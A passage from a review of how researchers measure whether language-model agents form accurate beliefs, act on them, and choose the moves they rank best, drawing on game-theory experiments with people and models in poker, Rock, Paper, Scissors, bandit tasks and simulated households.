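The follow-up also has some evidence about belief use. The newer Gemini models usually acted on a belief when it was confident and correct. In one set of games, Gemini 3.7 Flash took the royal piece in 65 of the 70 cases where the piece was open to capture and the model had given it a probability of at least 0.5. But the newer Gemini models were that confident in only 16% to 22% of such opportunities.

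### Beliefs that do not move

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found a different fault in language model agents doing household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld. An agent goes to a table, reads that there is a knife on it, and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured the agent's belief before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. At each point they added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact and compared the model's scores for the two answers. To remove bias from the question's wording, they subtracted the score difference for the same question asked without any history.

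Before acting, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, and before seeing the result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result moved them only slightly in the right direction, and on average they remained wrong. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. (Ilanyan and Jain use the same term for Llama's poker beliefs, but updates that are too large are a different fault.)

The agents' errors at the end are unsurprising, because the researchers had picked cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the observation. In a separate check, the yes-or-no answers agreed with the agent's next thought more than 90% of the time. The more informative result is that the error was already there before the observation arrived, so it came from what the agent expected its action to do.

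In a further experiment, adding a description of the true state to the history corrected the agents' beliefs and raised their success rate, so they could act on the right information when they had it. In another, the history was cut to the last two turns, which still included the crucial observation, but 95% of the cases still showed inertia. This rules out a long history as the main cause. The researchers then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw and restate their belief before choosing a move. Across their benchmarks, this raised success on unfamiliar tasks by an average of 9 percentage points.

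### Changing the evidence and watching the belief

A gap between *b* and *m* can have different causes. A researcher can narrow them down by changing one thing the agent sees and measuring how its belief changes.

Editing a single observation tests whether the agent draws the right inference from it. For a player with the Queen against the opponent who bluffs half the Jacks, changing the bet to a check should raise the probability of the Jack from 1/3 to 1. If the agent's probability doesn't change, the agent has missed the observation or failed to connect it with the hidden card. If it falls, the agent misunderstands what a bet means, and if it rises by the wrong amount, the agent misjudges the strength of the evidence. Testing whether the probability moves in the right direction requires only a rough idea of the opponent, since a bet makes the King more likely whenever the opponent bets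 Kings more often than Jacks.

Reordering the evidence tests an agent's beliefs without requiring a correct posterior to compare them with. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that order makes no difference to a rational reasoner when the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. For example, if an opponent's bluffing rate is fixed, shuffling the record of earlier hands should not change a player's estimate of that rate. People often fail this test by giving too much weight to the earliest or latest evidence, as in work by Hogarth and Einhorn cited in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Language models can fail it too. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model ended with different beliefs when it received the same observations in different orders, while a standard statistical model always ended in the same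 state.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the effect of coming first by subtracting the model's average belief when an item appears later in the sequence from its belief when the item appears first. For evidence in favour of a claim, a positive result means that the model gives too much weight to what it sees first. Some order effects are justified, however, because the order of moves within a hand is itself evidence, and recent hands should count for more if an opponent may have changed strategy.

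Even the order of the answer options can change a model's belief. In Joshi's follow-up, changing the order in which the prompt listed the opponent's pieces moved Flash-Lite's belief by an average of 0.18 in total variation distance. If two answers are 0.18 apart, at least one must be 0.09 or more from the correct posterior, whatever that posterior is. A test like this should also repeat the same order several times, because a model that samples its answers will vary even when the prompt is unchanged.

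A researcher can test memory by lengthening the history, for example with completed hands against other players, while leaving the relevant evidence in place. If the belief gets worse as the history grows and recovers when the researcher removes the additions, the agent is losing track of evidence that it can otherwise interpret. Length can also disrupt the measurement. In Joshi's first study, the share of Flash-Lite's answers in a valid format fell from 86% in its first 25 moves to 48% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, with no hidden royal piece, it fell from 86% to 66%, so about half of the decline had nothing to do with hidden information. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracks beliefs turn by turn as evidence accumulates, which can show when an error begins.

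Irrelevant or repeated evidence should not change the player's belief. A researcher can test this by mentioning the result of a hand between two strangers, or by reporting the same bet twice. The player is treating noise as information if the strangers' result changes its probability for the Jack, and counting the same evidence twice if the repeated report does. Any new fact the researcher adds must be independent of the hidden card, which rules out most things an opponent might say at the table.

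Finally, the researcher can tell the agent the prior. If Llama had read that 66% of the opponent's possible hands were weak before any betting, and had then given sensible beliefs, its main problem would have been not knowing or not recalling the base rate. If it had still answered 17%, the problem would have been how it combined the base rate with the betting. Telling the agent the opponent's strategy works in the same way. A player might put the probability of a Jack at 1/2 after a bet, then read that this opponent bluffs with half its Jacks. If it changes its answer to 1/3, it can apply Bayes' rule and had only assumed a different strategy. If it still answers 1/2, it has either ignored the new information or cannot work out what follows from it.

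## Belief use: comparing what players predict with what they play

A researcher can test belief use by asking a player for its belief and checking whether its move is a best response to that belief. Economists developed the test with human players, mostly in games where both players choose simultaneously. In these games, the hidden state is the opponent's choice, and a belief gives a probability for each of the opponent's options.

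### People who do not act on their own predictions

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 games in which each player made one choice from three options without seeing the other's choice. They also stated how likely their opponent was to choose each option. On average, players failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds if they had chosen at random. Even after allowing for random errors, a statistical model rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both the players' statements and their moves.

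The players' predictions showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves. In an earlier working paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people pay more attention to the opponent's payoffs when they state a belief than when they choose a move. A player who ignores those payoffs might treat the opponent's three options as equally likely and pick whatever does best on average. When later asked what the opponent will do, the same player might look at the opponent's payoffs and predict one option in particular. That player would have acted on a belief, but a cruder one than the belief stated later.

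*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found more consistency in ten games of the same size. Each had a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Players best-responded to their stated beliefs 67.2% of the time and made the equilibrium move 70.2% of the time.

An overview of seven such studies by Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, has rates from 52% to 89%. The raw rates are hard to compare because random choice succeeds half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. A simple correction is to calculate how much of the distance from chance to perfect consistency the players covered:

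$$\frac{\text{rate}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}} .$$

The overview reports that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players chose the best response to their stated beliefs 52% of the time, which covers 28% of the distance from chance to 100%. Rey-Biel's players covered 51% of that distance. One study of games with two options found a higher rate, 57%, but this covers only 14% of the distance because choosing at random between two options already gives 50%.

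People may also care about something other than the points that the researcher counts. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) therefore compared players' choices with their stated values as well as their stated beliefs. They also gave players a structured way to think through each decision. Only just over half of the choices were consistent with these values and beliefs, so unusual preferences and hasty thinking are unlikely to fully explain why players fail to best respond.

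Asking players to state their beliefs can change how they play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects of this kind in their one-shot games, but Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking could change how people played a repeated game. A researcher who asks before every round may therefore be studying players who think more carefully than they otherwise would.

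### Unstable beliefs and unreliable choices

A mismatch can arise because the player's choices or beliefs are erratic. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured both in a family of games with the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's, and each point adds to the chance of winning a prize.

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
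|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

The players faced each of six values of X several times and never learned the results, so any change in a player's stated belief about the same game was noise.

If X is 80, Up is player 1's best response whenever the probability of Left is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, Up earns 24 points on average and Down earns 14, but Up earns nothing 70% of the time. Over a range of beliefs like this one, where the option with the higher average was also more likely to earn nothing, people in this role chose the option with the lower average more than half the time. Friedman and Ward attribute this to players valuing each additional point less than the one before. Ordinary caution about money does not explain this, because someone who only wanted the best chance of winning the prize would have valued every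 point equally.

People in the role of player 2 held inaccurate beliefs about player 1. They expected Up overwhelmingly when X was large and Down when it was small, but player 1 chose Up and Down about equally often at every value of X.

Friedman and Ward then calculated how often players would have chosen each option without one source of noise. To remove the noise in actions, they replaced every move with the best response to the player's stated belief. To remove the noise in beliefs, they gave every player the opponents' true frequencies and used a fitted model of imperfect choice to predict the moves. Neither version closely reproduced the actual frequencies. Correct beliefs with noisy choices came closer for player 1, so noise in actions mattered more in that role, while best responses to noisy beliefs came closer for player 2. Roles were assigned at random, so a person's position in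 a game can determine which kind of failure is larger.

Their analysis mostly treats the stated belief as the one that guided the move, an assumption that Wolff and Folli question. They asked 55 people to choose one of four labelled boxes, and paid them €7 if the choice differed from that of a randomly drawn participant in an earlier experiment. The best response is the box that the earlier participant is least likely to have chosen. Before each of the 24 choices, players saw a sample of 0 to 360 earlier decisions. About 68% of choices were best responses regardless of sample size, although Wolff and Folli had expected larger samples to make people more consistent.

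To explain this, Wolff and Folli propose that a person has a range of plausible probabilities in mind, rather than a single one, and draws one from the range whenever they make a decision or answer a question. In their example, a fan offered a bet on a football match puts the odds of winning at 60:40 and accepts, but on the way home remembers an injured striker and puts them at 33:67. Information narrows the range when it agrees with what the person already thought, but can widen it when the two conflict. In the experiment, these effects cancelled out on average.

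The researchers devised this model after seeing the surprising result, so the first experiment is weak evidence for it. Two later experiments tested it. In one, players stated their beliefs, then stated them again seven seconds later with no new information. Many gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. In the other, players also reported how certain they were, and the results gave further evidence that uncertainty lowers consistency.

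The effect on the test can be large. Suppose a poker player with the Queen faces a bet, and its belief that the opponent holds the Jack averages 1/3 but varies each time the player forms it. Calling is the best response whenever the belief is above 1/4. If the beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4, which is fairly wide, 37% of them fall below 1/4. A player who forms one belief to report and another to choose a move will then appear consistent only 54% of the time, although each move is a best response to the belief behind it. With parameters 20 and 40, which give the same average but a much narrower spread, the player will appear consistent about 85% of the time. Asking for the belief twice, as Wolff and Folli did, shows how much of the inconsistency could come from this variation.

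### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions and moves of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. In one game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only by choosing the same option. If both choose GPT-4's favourite, it receives 10 points and its partner 7, and if both choose the partner's favourite, the amounts are reversed. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. The researchers programmed a partner to alternate between the two options for ten rounds, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

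GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it coordinated with the partner in only half of the rounds. It did the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, changed the story or altered the payoffs. To find out whether GPT-4 had missed the partner's alternating pattern, they ran the game again and asked it to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the prompt presented the game as one between two other players.

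GPT-4 earned 10 points in each of the five odd rounds and nothing in the even ones, for a total of 50. Matching the partner every time would have earned 85, or 35 more. GPT-4 lost 14 of those 35 points in rounds 2 and 4, before it could reliably predict the partner's move. It lost the other 21 in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could predict the move and would have gained 7 points per round by matching it.

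In rounds 6 and 8, GPT-4 may have insisted on its favourite in the hope that its partner would give in. That would have been reasonable, since it did not know the partner was following a script. Its predictions of the partner's next move do not show whether it expected this to work. Round 10 is easier to interpret because there were no later rounds to influence, so giving up 7 points had no strategic purpose.

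The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and coordination rose from 50% to 80%. They also tested this prompt with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the game against GPT-4. Those who faced the predict-first version coordinated with it more often, earned more points, and were more likely to think they were playing against a person.

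The same test would reveal nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the researchers also used, because a test of belief use needs a game in which the best move depends on what the player believes. In their version, a player who defects earns 10 points instead of 8 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting is the best response to every belief about the partner's current move. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, and it defected in every round when the prompt told it that the partner would defect only once. This play looked unforgiving, but it earned GPT-4 the most points and was consistent with any prediction it might have made.

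### Two kinds of regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors

Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to work out what others think, want or will do. Riemer and colleagues split it in two for language models. *Literal* theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behavior, and *functional* theory of mind is the ability to respond well to that behavior. They measure literal theory of mind by the distance between the partner's actions and the model's predictions of them, which in their experiments is the percentage of wrong predictions. For functional theory of mind, they use regret over *T* rounds:

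$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's reward in round *t* and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward of the best policy against that partner. A further quantity, $\Delta_{\text{ToM}}$, is the regret of an imaginary player that always best-responds to the model's predictions. Dividing either figure by *T* gives the average loss per round.

In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have an average regret of 1 per round.

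| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if acting on predictions | Regret in play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 | 0.492 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 | 0.923 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 | 0.738 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 | 0.917 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.044 |

Wrong predictions account for only a small part of the lost points. Mixtral mispredicted 3.3% of moves. Responding to a wrong prediction turns a win into a tie or a loss, which lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, so these errors account for 0.050 points per round. The remaining 0.492 points per round are the sum of the use and choice terms. Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move correctly but played hardly better than a random player. The learning program, which started without knowing the payoffs, did much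 better than any of the language models by trying moves and tracking the results.

The size of this gap depends a lot on how the researcher obtains the prediction. For the figures in the table, the model continued a record of the game, and a long run of "Rock" is easy to continue. The fine-tuned Chat version of Llama 2 predicted slightly worse than the original but played slightly better. When the researchers asked Mixtral for predictions in a question-and-answer format, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they also asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing, but it played better than in the plain question-and-answer format. Actual regret minus the regret of acting on the predictions was 0.492 with the original prompt, 0.275 with questions and answers, and −0.350 with step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the prompt, the same model in the same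 game can therefore appear to fail to use good predictions or to play much better than it would by acting on its predictions.

### Telling the model what its partner will do

Riemer and colleagues also put the prediction directly into the prompt for the move, as Akata and colleagues had done. Mixtral's predictions were then 92.0% accurate, and following them would have left a regret of 0.119. Its actual regret was 0.643, lower than the 0.881 it had with the question-and-answer prompt but still far above what it could have achieved by using the prediction in its prompt.

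In a setup called Oracle prompting, Llama 3 70B Instruct was told the partner's actual next move before choosing its own, so it did not have to predict anything. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.238 per round, compared with 0.444 when it had to predict the move itself. Supplying a correct belief thus removed a little under half of the regret. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward lowered the regret to 0.153. The learning program had a regret of 0.083, although it was given neither the payoffs nor the partner's move.

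A player that knows its opponent will choose Rock needs only the rule that Paper beats Rock. To see what the model was relying on, the researchers kept the opponent's move and the instruction to maximise reward in the prompt, but removed other parts. Without the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. Without the payoffs, it fell to 0.103. The model apparently could not work out the winning move from the payoffs, but did well when it could see which moves had won before and repeat them, which requires no belief about the opponent.

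The pattern was different in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model's regret was 0.767 when it had both the record and the payoffs, but only 0.2 to 0.25 when either was removed. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble reasoning over long prompts. If so, the results reflect difficulty combining several pieces of information more than a problem with beliefs in particular.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had the opposite profile. It is a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It predicted only 63.7% of the fixed partner's moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Acting on those predictions would have produced a regret of 0.544, but its actual regret was 0.074, slightly lower than the learning program's. The use and choice terms therefore add up to −0.470, as they would for a player that calls correctly despite a belief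 that favours folding. Either the model did not use its stated predictions to choose its moves, or the prediction prompt did not elicit the beliefs behind them.

The model did less well against a partner that played in a tit-for-tat style, reacting to earlier moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 in Rock, Paper, Scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its regret was 4.789, even though it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves. To play well against such a partner, a player must predict the next move and also consider how its own move will change what the partner does later.

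### A belief and a move at every decision

Matrix games have no hidden cards and no bets to interpret. Kingston and colleagues extended the test to games that have both, using three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. Besides Kuhn poker, the models played four games:

- Leduc poker, which has a second betting round and a shared card
- Goofspiel, in which players bid cards at the same time
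- Liar's Dice, with one die for each player
- Dark Hex on a two-by-two board

The models faced an opponent that always bets, a program trained by playing against itself, a computed equilibrium strategy, and a program that plays the best response to its own Bayesian beliefs. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, this last program used a fixed policy instead. In the main experiment, the models had no memory of earlier hands and made almost 1.2 million decisions, stating a belief with each one.

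| Model | Distance of belief from equilibrium posterior | Consistency with stated belief | Chance | Margin over chance where moves vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.19 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.390 | 0.361 | −0.04 |

The consistency column gives the average probability that the model assigned to best responses. The margins in the last column are based on the moves it played and exclude matchups where most of its moves did not depend on the situation.

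The chance level is the share of legal moves that are best responses to the stated belief, which is how often a player moving at random would appear consistent. It is 50% in Kuhn poker but 12% in Liar's Dice, where a player can have as many as twelve options. Qwen's moves in Liar's Dice agreed with its beliefs 44% of the time, but chance for its decisions was 14%, so it exceeded chance by more than any model did in Kuhn poker. Across all the games, the models covered between 5% and 24% of the distance from chance to perfect consistency. The people in the studies by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker and by Rey-Biel covered 28% and 51%, though in very different games.

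### Moves that never change

A chance level based on random moves can mislead when a model makes the same move every time. Suppose a model always folds the Queen and states beliefs that favour folding in 60% of cases. Its moves will match its beliefs 60% of the time, 10 points above the 50% chance level, even though its beliefs have no effect on its moves. If its beliefs favoured folding in only 40% of cases, the same model would score 10 points below chance.

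Kingston and colleagues therefore checked whether the models' moves responded to the situation. They grouped decisions with the same legal moves and the same player going first. If a model made the same move throughout a group, despite seeing different cards or bets, they counted those decisions as blind to the state. Of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, 46 had enough variety for the check. In 8 of these, the equilibrium player's most likely move did not vary either, so a constant move did not indicate a problem. Among the other 38, the model's move varied within no group in 10 combinations, within some groups in 20, and within every group in 8.

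The clearest cases were in poker, where OLMo ignored the state at every decision in Kuhn poker and Mistral did the same in Leduc. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in Leduc, Mistral still chose the move with the same name in all 177 situations they compared, so it was not just choosing whichever option came first.

This is why the last column of the table covers only matchups in which fewer than half of the decisions were blind to the state. Qwen had 12 of these, and Mistral and OLMo had four each. The margins of 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral are good evidence that their moves are related to their stated beliefs in those matchups, though the relation is weak. OLMo's margin of −0.04 provides no evidence of a relation.

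Some of the rigidity arose because the main experiment always used each model's most likely answer. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, the number of matchups with completely constant moves fell from 16 to 5, and OLMo's moves in Kuhn poker were no longer constant. A single stray move removes a matchup from this count, so the drop does not show that the models had started basing their moves on their cards. The belief results barely changed, with distances from the posterior between 0.252 and 0.298 and consistency between 0.402 and 0.535.

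### Two prompts, two opponents

The low consistency may also be due to a difference between the prompts. The belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent. A model that holds the Queen and faces a bet might state a probability of 0.2 that the opponent holds the Jack, because an unexploitable opponent seldom bluffs, and then call because it assumes an ordinary opponent who bluffs more. The test would count the call as inconsistent because folding is the best response to 0.2, although each answer is reasonable for the opponent assumed. Kingston and colleagues regard this as the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

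If the models had acted on a more accurate belief than the one they stated, their moves should have matched the best response to the equilibrium posterior more often than the best response to the stated belief. Overall, they matched the two about equally often. Qwen's margin over chance was 0.18 for its stated belief and 0.19 for the posterior, and Mistral's margins were 0.07 and 0.10. (These include the matchups with constant moves, which is why Mistral's are lower than in the table.) The models also didn't follow their beliefs more closely when those beliefs were more accurate.

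Near-ties in payoff do not explain the result either. Counting every move within 0.01 of the best payoff as a best response raised both the consistency and the chance level, and left Qwen's margin over chance at 0.15.

The average distance from the posterior also overstates how well the models updated. At the first decision of a hand there is often nothing to infer, so a model can be right by repeating the initial probabilities. At later decisions, the stated beliefs were about 0.42 from the posterior, even though the prompt set out the calculation in three steps. A player who never updated would have been 0.42 to 0.49 away. These models therefore had trouble forming beliefs as well as using them.

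Giving the models a summary of earlier hands, either alone or with a transcript of recent ones, made their moves less rigid in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where this was possible. It did not make them follow their beliefs much more closely, and consistency stayed between 0.35 and 0.55. The models' beliefs moved farther from the equilibrium posterior, which is not necessarily worse if they were learning how their opponents actually played.

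### Belief questions in household tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to larger models and longer tasks. The study put two or more language model agents in a simulated 3D house, where each could enter only some of the rooms and send a limited number of messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in while only another can reach it. To succeed, the agents had to work out who needed which facts and pass them on in time. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what the others knew, such as what state another agent believed the fridge to be in.

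Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini Pro, attempted two sets of tasks. On the hard set, they answered the belief questions correctly in 45% of attempts on average, with Gemini Pro the highest at 63.3%. But no model completed any hard task in all three attempts.

The score of zero exaggerates the gap because a task counts only if the model succeeds on three attempts in a row. Individual attempts succeeded between 3.3% and 8.3% of the time, depending on the model. If every task were equally difficult, a model with an 8.3% success rate would succeed on all three attempts for only about one task in 1,750. A fairer comparison is 45% on the belief questions against about 5% on single attempts at the task.

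Even that comparison is uneven, because a belief question requires one answer, while a task requires a series of correct moves and messages from several agents. The hard set was also deliberately difficult. The program that wrote its tasks worked from examples, 90% of which a group of frontier models had failed. That group included two of the seven models tested, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2. On the standard set, where that share was 80%, the gap disappeared for some models and reversed for others. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, while Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but answered the belief questions correctly in 27.5%.

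Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete it when every agent had all the private information. This rules out tasks that were too hard for other reasons, such as navigation. It does not separate belief formation from belief use, because sharing all the information also removes the need to work out what a partner knows.

The researchers examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach. In seven others, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. Such an agent may not have realised that its partner lacked the fact, or may have realised it and done nothing. The belief questions came at the end of the attempt,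 when the partner's mistake might already have revealed what it did not know. A correct answer at that point does not establish what the agent believed when the message would have helped.

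## Action choice: working out the best move and playing another

To detect an action choice failure, a researcher needs a record, made before the move, of how the agent ranked its options. An explanation given afterwards is not enough, because a model that has just folded may produce reasons for folding even if it ranked another action first.

Researchers can take the ranking of moves from a reinforcement learning agent's computed values or, as in the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, from the moves a language model picks when made to choose during its reasoning. A language model can also write a score for each option or state its decision before it outputs the move. These measurements can disagree. Suppose a model scores calling above folding, but then concludes that it should fold, and folds. This is a choice failure if the researcher takes the scores as the ranking, but a use failure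 if the researcher takes the conclusion. Much of the evidence for choice failures therefore depends on which measurement a study used.

### Possible causes and how to test for them

An agent can depart from its ranking for several reasons, and a researcher can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Greed: preferring the best option tried so far | Make the agent try every option once | The agent then follows its ranking |
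| Habit: copying the most frequent past move | Repeat one move in the history | The agent plays that move more often |
| Bias towards a label or position | Shuffle the names and the order separately | The choice stays with the name or position, whatever it pays |
| Second thoughts | Force a choice as soon as the ranking is complete | The forced move matches the ranking |
| Sampling noise | Set the sampling temperature to zero | The mismatches disappear |
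| Failed execution | Let a program carry out the stated choice | The mismatches disappear |

An agent can be biased toward an action's name or toward its position in the list of options, so the two need separate tests. For example, Mistral had a fixed move in Leduc poker, and it still chose the move with that name when Kingston and colleagues reversed the order of the options.

The sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model gives each option a score, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If calling scores one point higher than folding, the model calls 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.

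Noise can also enter earlier, because the model samples its reasoning too. Okcu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, yet the last forced choice matched the move in every decision, so the final draw added no visible noise. They also inserted a sentence into the reasoning asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the model's preferred move every time if the probability of the move it eventually played was still below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence switched it in only 9.6% of cases. A stray sentence in the reasoning could therefore change the ranking, and comparing the final ranking with the move would not reveal this.

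### Gemma 2 and the untried buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for a gap between ranking and move in a bandit task. The player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average payoff. Pressing the best button found so far earns a known reward, while pressing another might reveal a better one. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm balances the two by giving each button a score:

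$$\text{score}=\text{average payoff}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. Suppose that after ten presses, red has paid 0.6 on average over eight presses and blue has paid 0.4 over two. Red scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36 and blue scores 0.4 + 1.52 = 1.92, so the algorithm presses blue, whose true average is less certain. A button that nobody has pressed has *n* = 0 and an infinite score, so it always comes first.

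The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, compute every button's score and act on the results. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest was the one with the highest true score. They called a press optimal if it was on that button, and greedy if it was on a button that scored highest only among those already tried.

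| Share of all decisions | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The paper puts the share of correct reasoning at 87% in its main text and 89% in an appendix, but its breakdown adds up to 90.3%. When Gemma reasoned correctly, it pressed the top-scoring button only 24% of the time and made the greedy choice 64% of the time. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this gap, because the researchers evaluated their models at a temperature of zero. Prompts stressing that an infinite score beats any other produced similar results.

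The gap is real, but narrower than these percentages suggest. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal rather than greedy. Every greedy press in the table therefore happened while at least one button was untried. All of them are the same failure, not trying an unknown button, and a model that never presses a particular button can repeat it at every step of a game. The reasoning test was also easy in these positions, because Gemma only had to give an untried button an infinite score, which takes no arithmetic.

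A sample response in the paper's 2025 version, where Schmied and colleagues first reported the experiment, makes the failure harder to classify. Gemma had pressed only blue and green. It gave them scores of 1.17 and 1.47, although its own formula gives about 1.6 for each. It correctly gave the other buttons infinite scores, but wrote that it would explore those later and that green had the highest score, then pressed green. The error came between the scores and this conclusion, which makes it a use failure, although comparing the press with the scores alone would make it a choice failure. A single response cannot show how many of the other greedy presses were use failures and how many were choice failures.

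Departing from the UCB algorithm did not always worsen results. In ordinary play with 20 buttons, where Gemma could use any method, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret after 50 presses than the algorithm did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, in which the algorithm uses many of its presses to try buttons for the first time.

*PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small models to read scientific papers, repeated the test with three buttons. Qwen 2.5-7B identified the top-scoring button in only 13.7% of steps, and pressed it in 41.6% of those steps. Random pressing would hit that button a third of the time, so the model barely acted on its scores, but its larger problem was computing them.

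### Habit, labels and training

Schmied and colleagues tested whether models copy the most frequent button by taking a history of random presses and repeating the last one up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest version, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button in the history had given a higher reward. The 27B version did so only 14% of the time, so simple copying does not explain its preference for buttons it had already tried.

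Labels had some influence. The 27B model tried about 65% of the options over a game when they were ten coloured buttons, and almost 90% when they were numbered arms. The wording of the task also changed slightly, so the colours may not fully explain the difference. A researcher can check for a bias towards particular words by shuffling the labels at every step and translating the history to match. Schmied and colleagues included this among their methods for encouraging exploration.

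They also trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received its payoff as a reward, and training made the reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. Regret generally fell, and the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. In the habit test, its rate of copying fell from 96% to 67%.

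The paper concludes that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured the gap in the 27B model because the smaller models struggled to compute the scores, but they trained the smaller models. A narrower gap would produce the greater exploration and lower regret seen after training, but so could a better habit unrelated to the scores. In a separate experiment, a model trained to imitate only the UCB algorithm's presses did about as well as one also trained on the algorithm's written calculations.

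Forcing the models to try every button once at the start was simpler and lowered regret at every model size. With it, the 27B model performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm. The model could evidently choose well among buttons whose rewards it had seen, so its weakness was in trying new ones. Adding a reward bonus during training for the first press of each button also helped, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Replacing a tenth of the presses with random ones helped only slightly.

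### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to move

We can separate belief use from action choice in a written response only if the model states its conclusion explicitly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied language models playing Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. Some prompts told the model to reason, write its decision on a separate line and then output its move.

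The stated decision and the move almost always agreed. They differed in 0.3% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek-v4-pro, which played fewer hands. Wang also tried inferring the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise". That method gave apparent mismatch rates of 26%, 22% and 33% respectively, because it often picked up a move that the model had mentioned only to reject. A study that extracts conclusions from free text can therefore report many choice failures that never happened. However, the decision line may itself prevent slips, because a model that has just written "call" only has to copy it.

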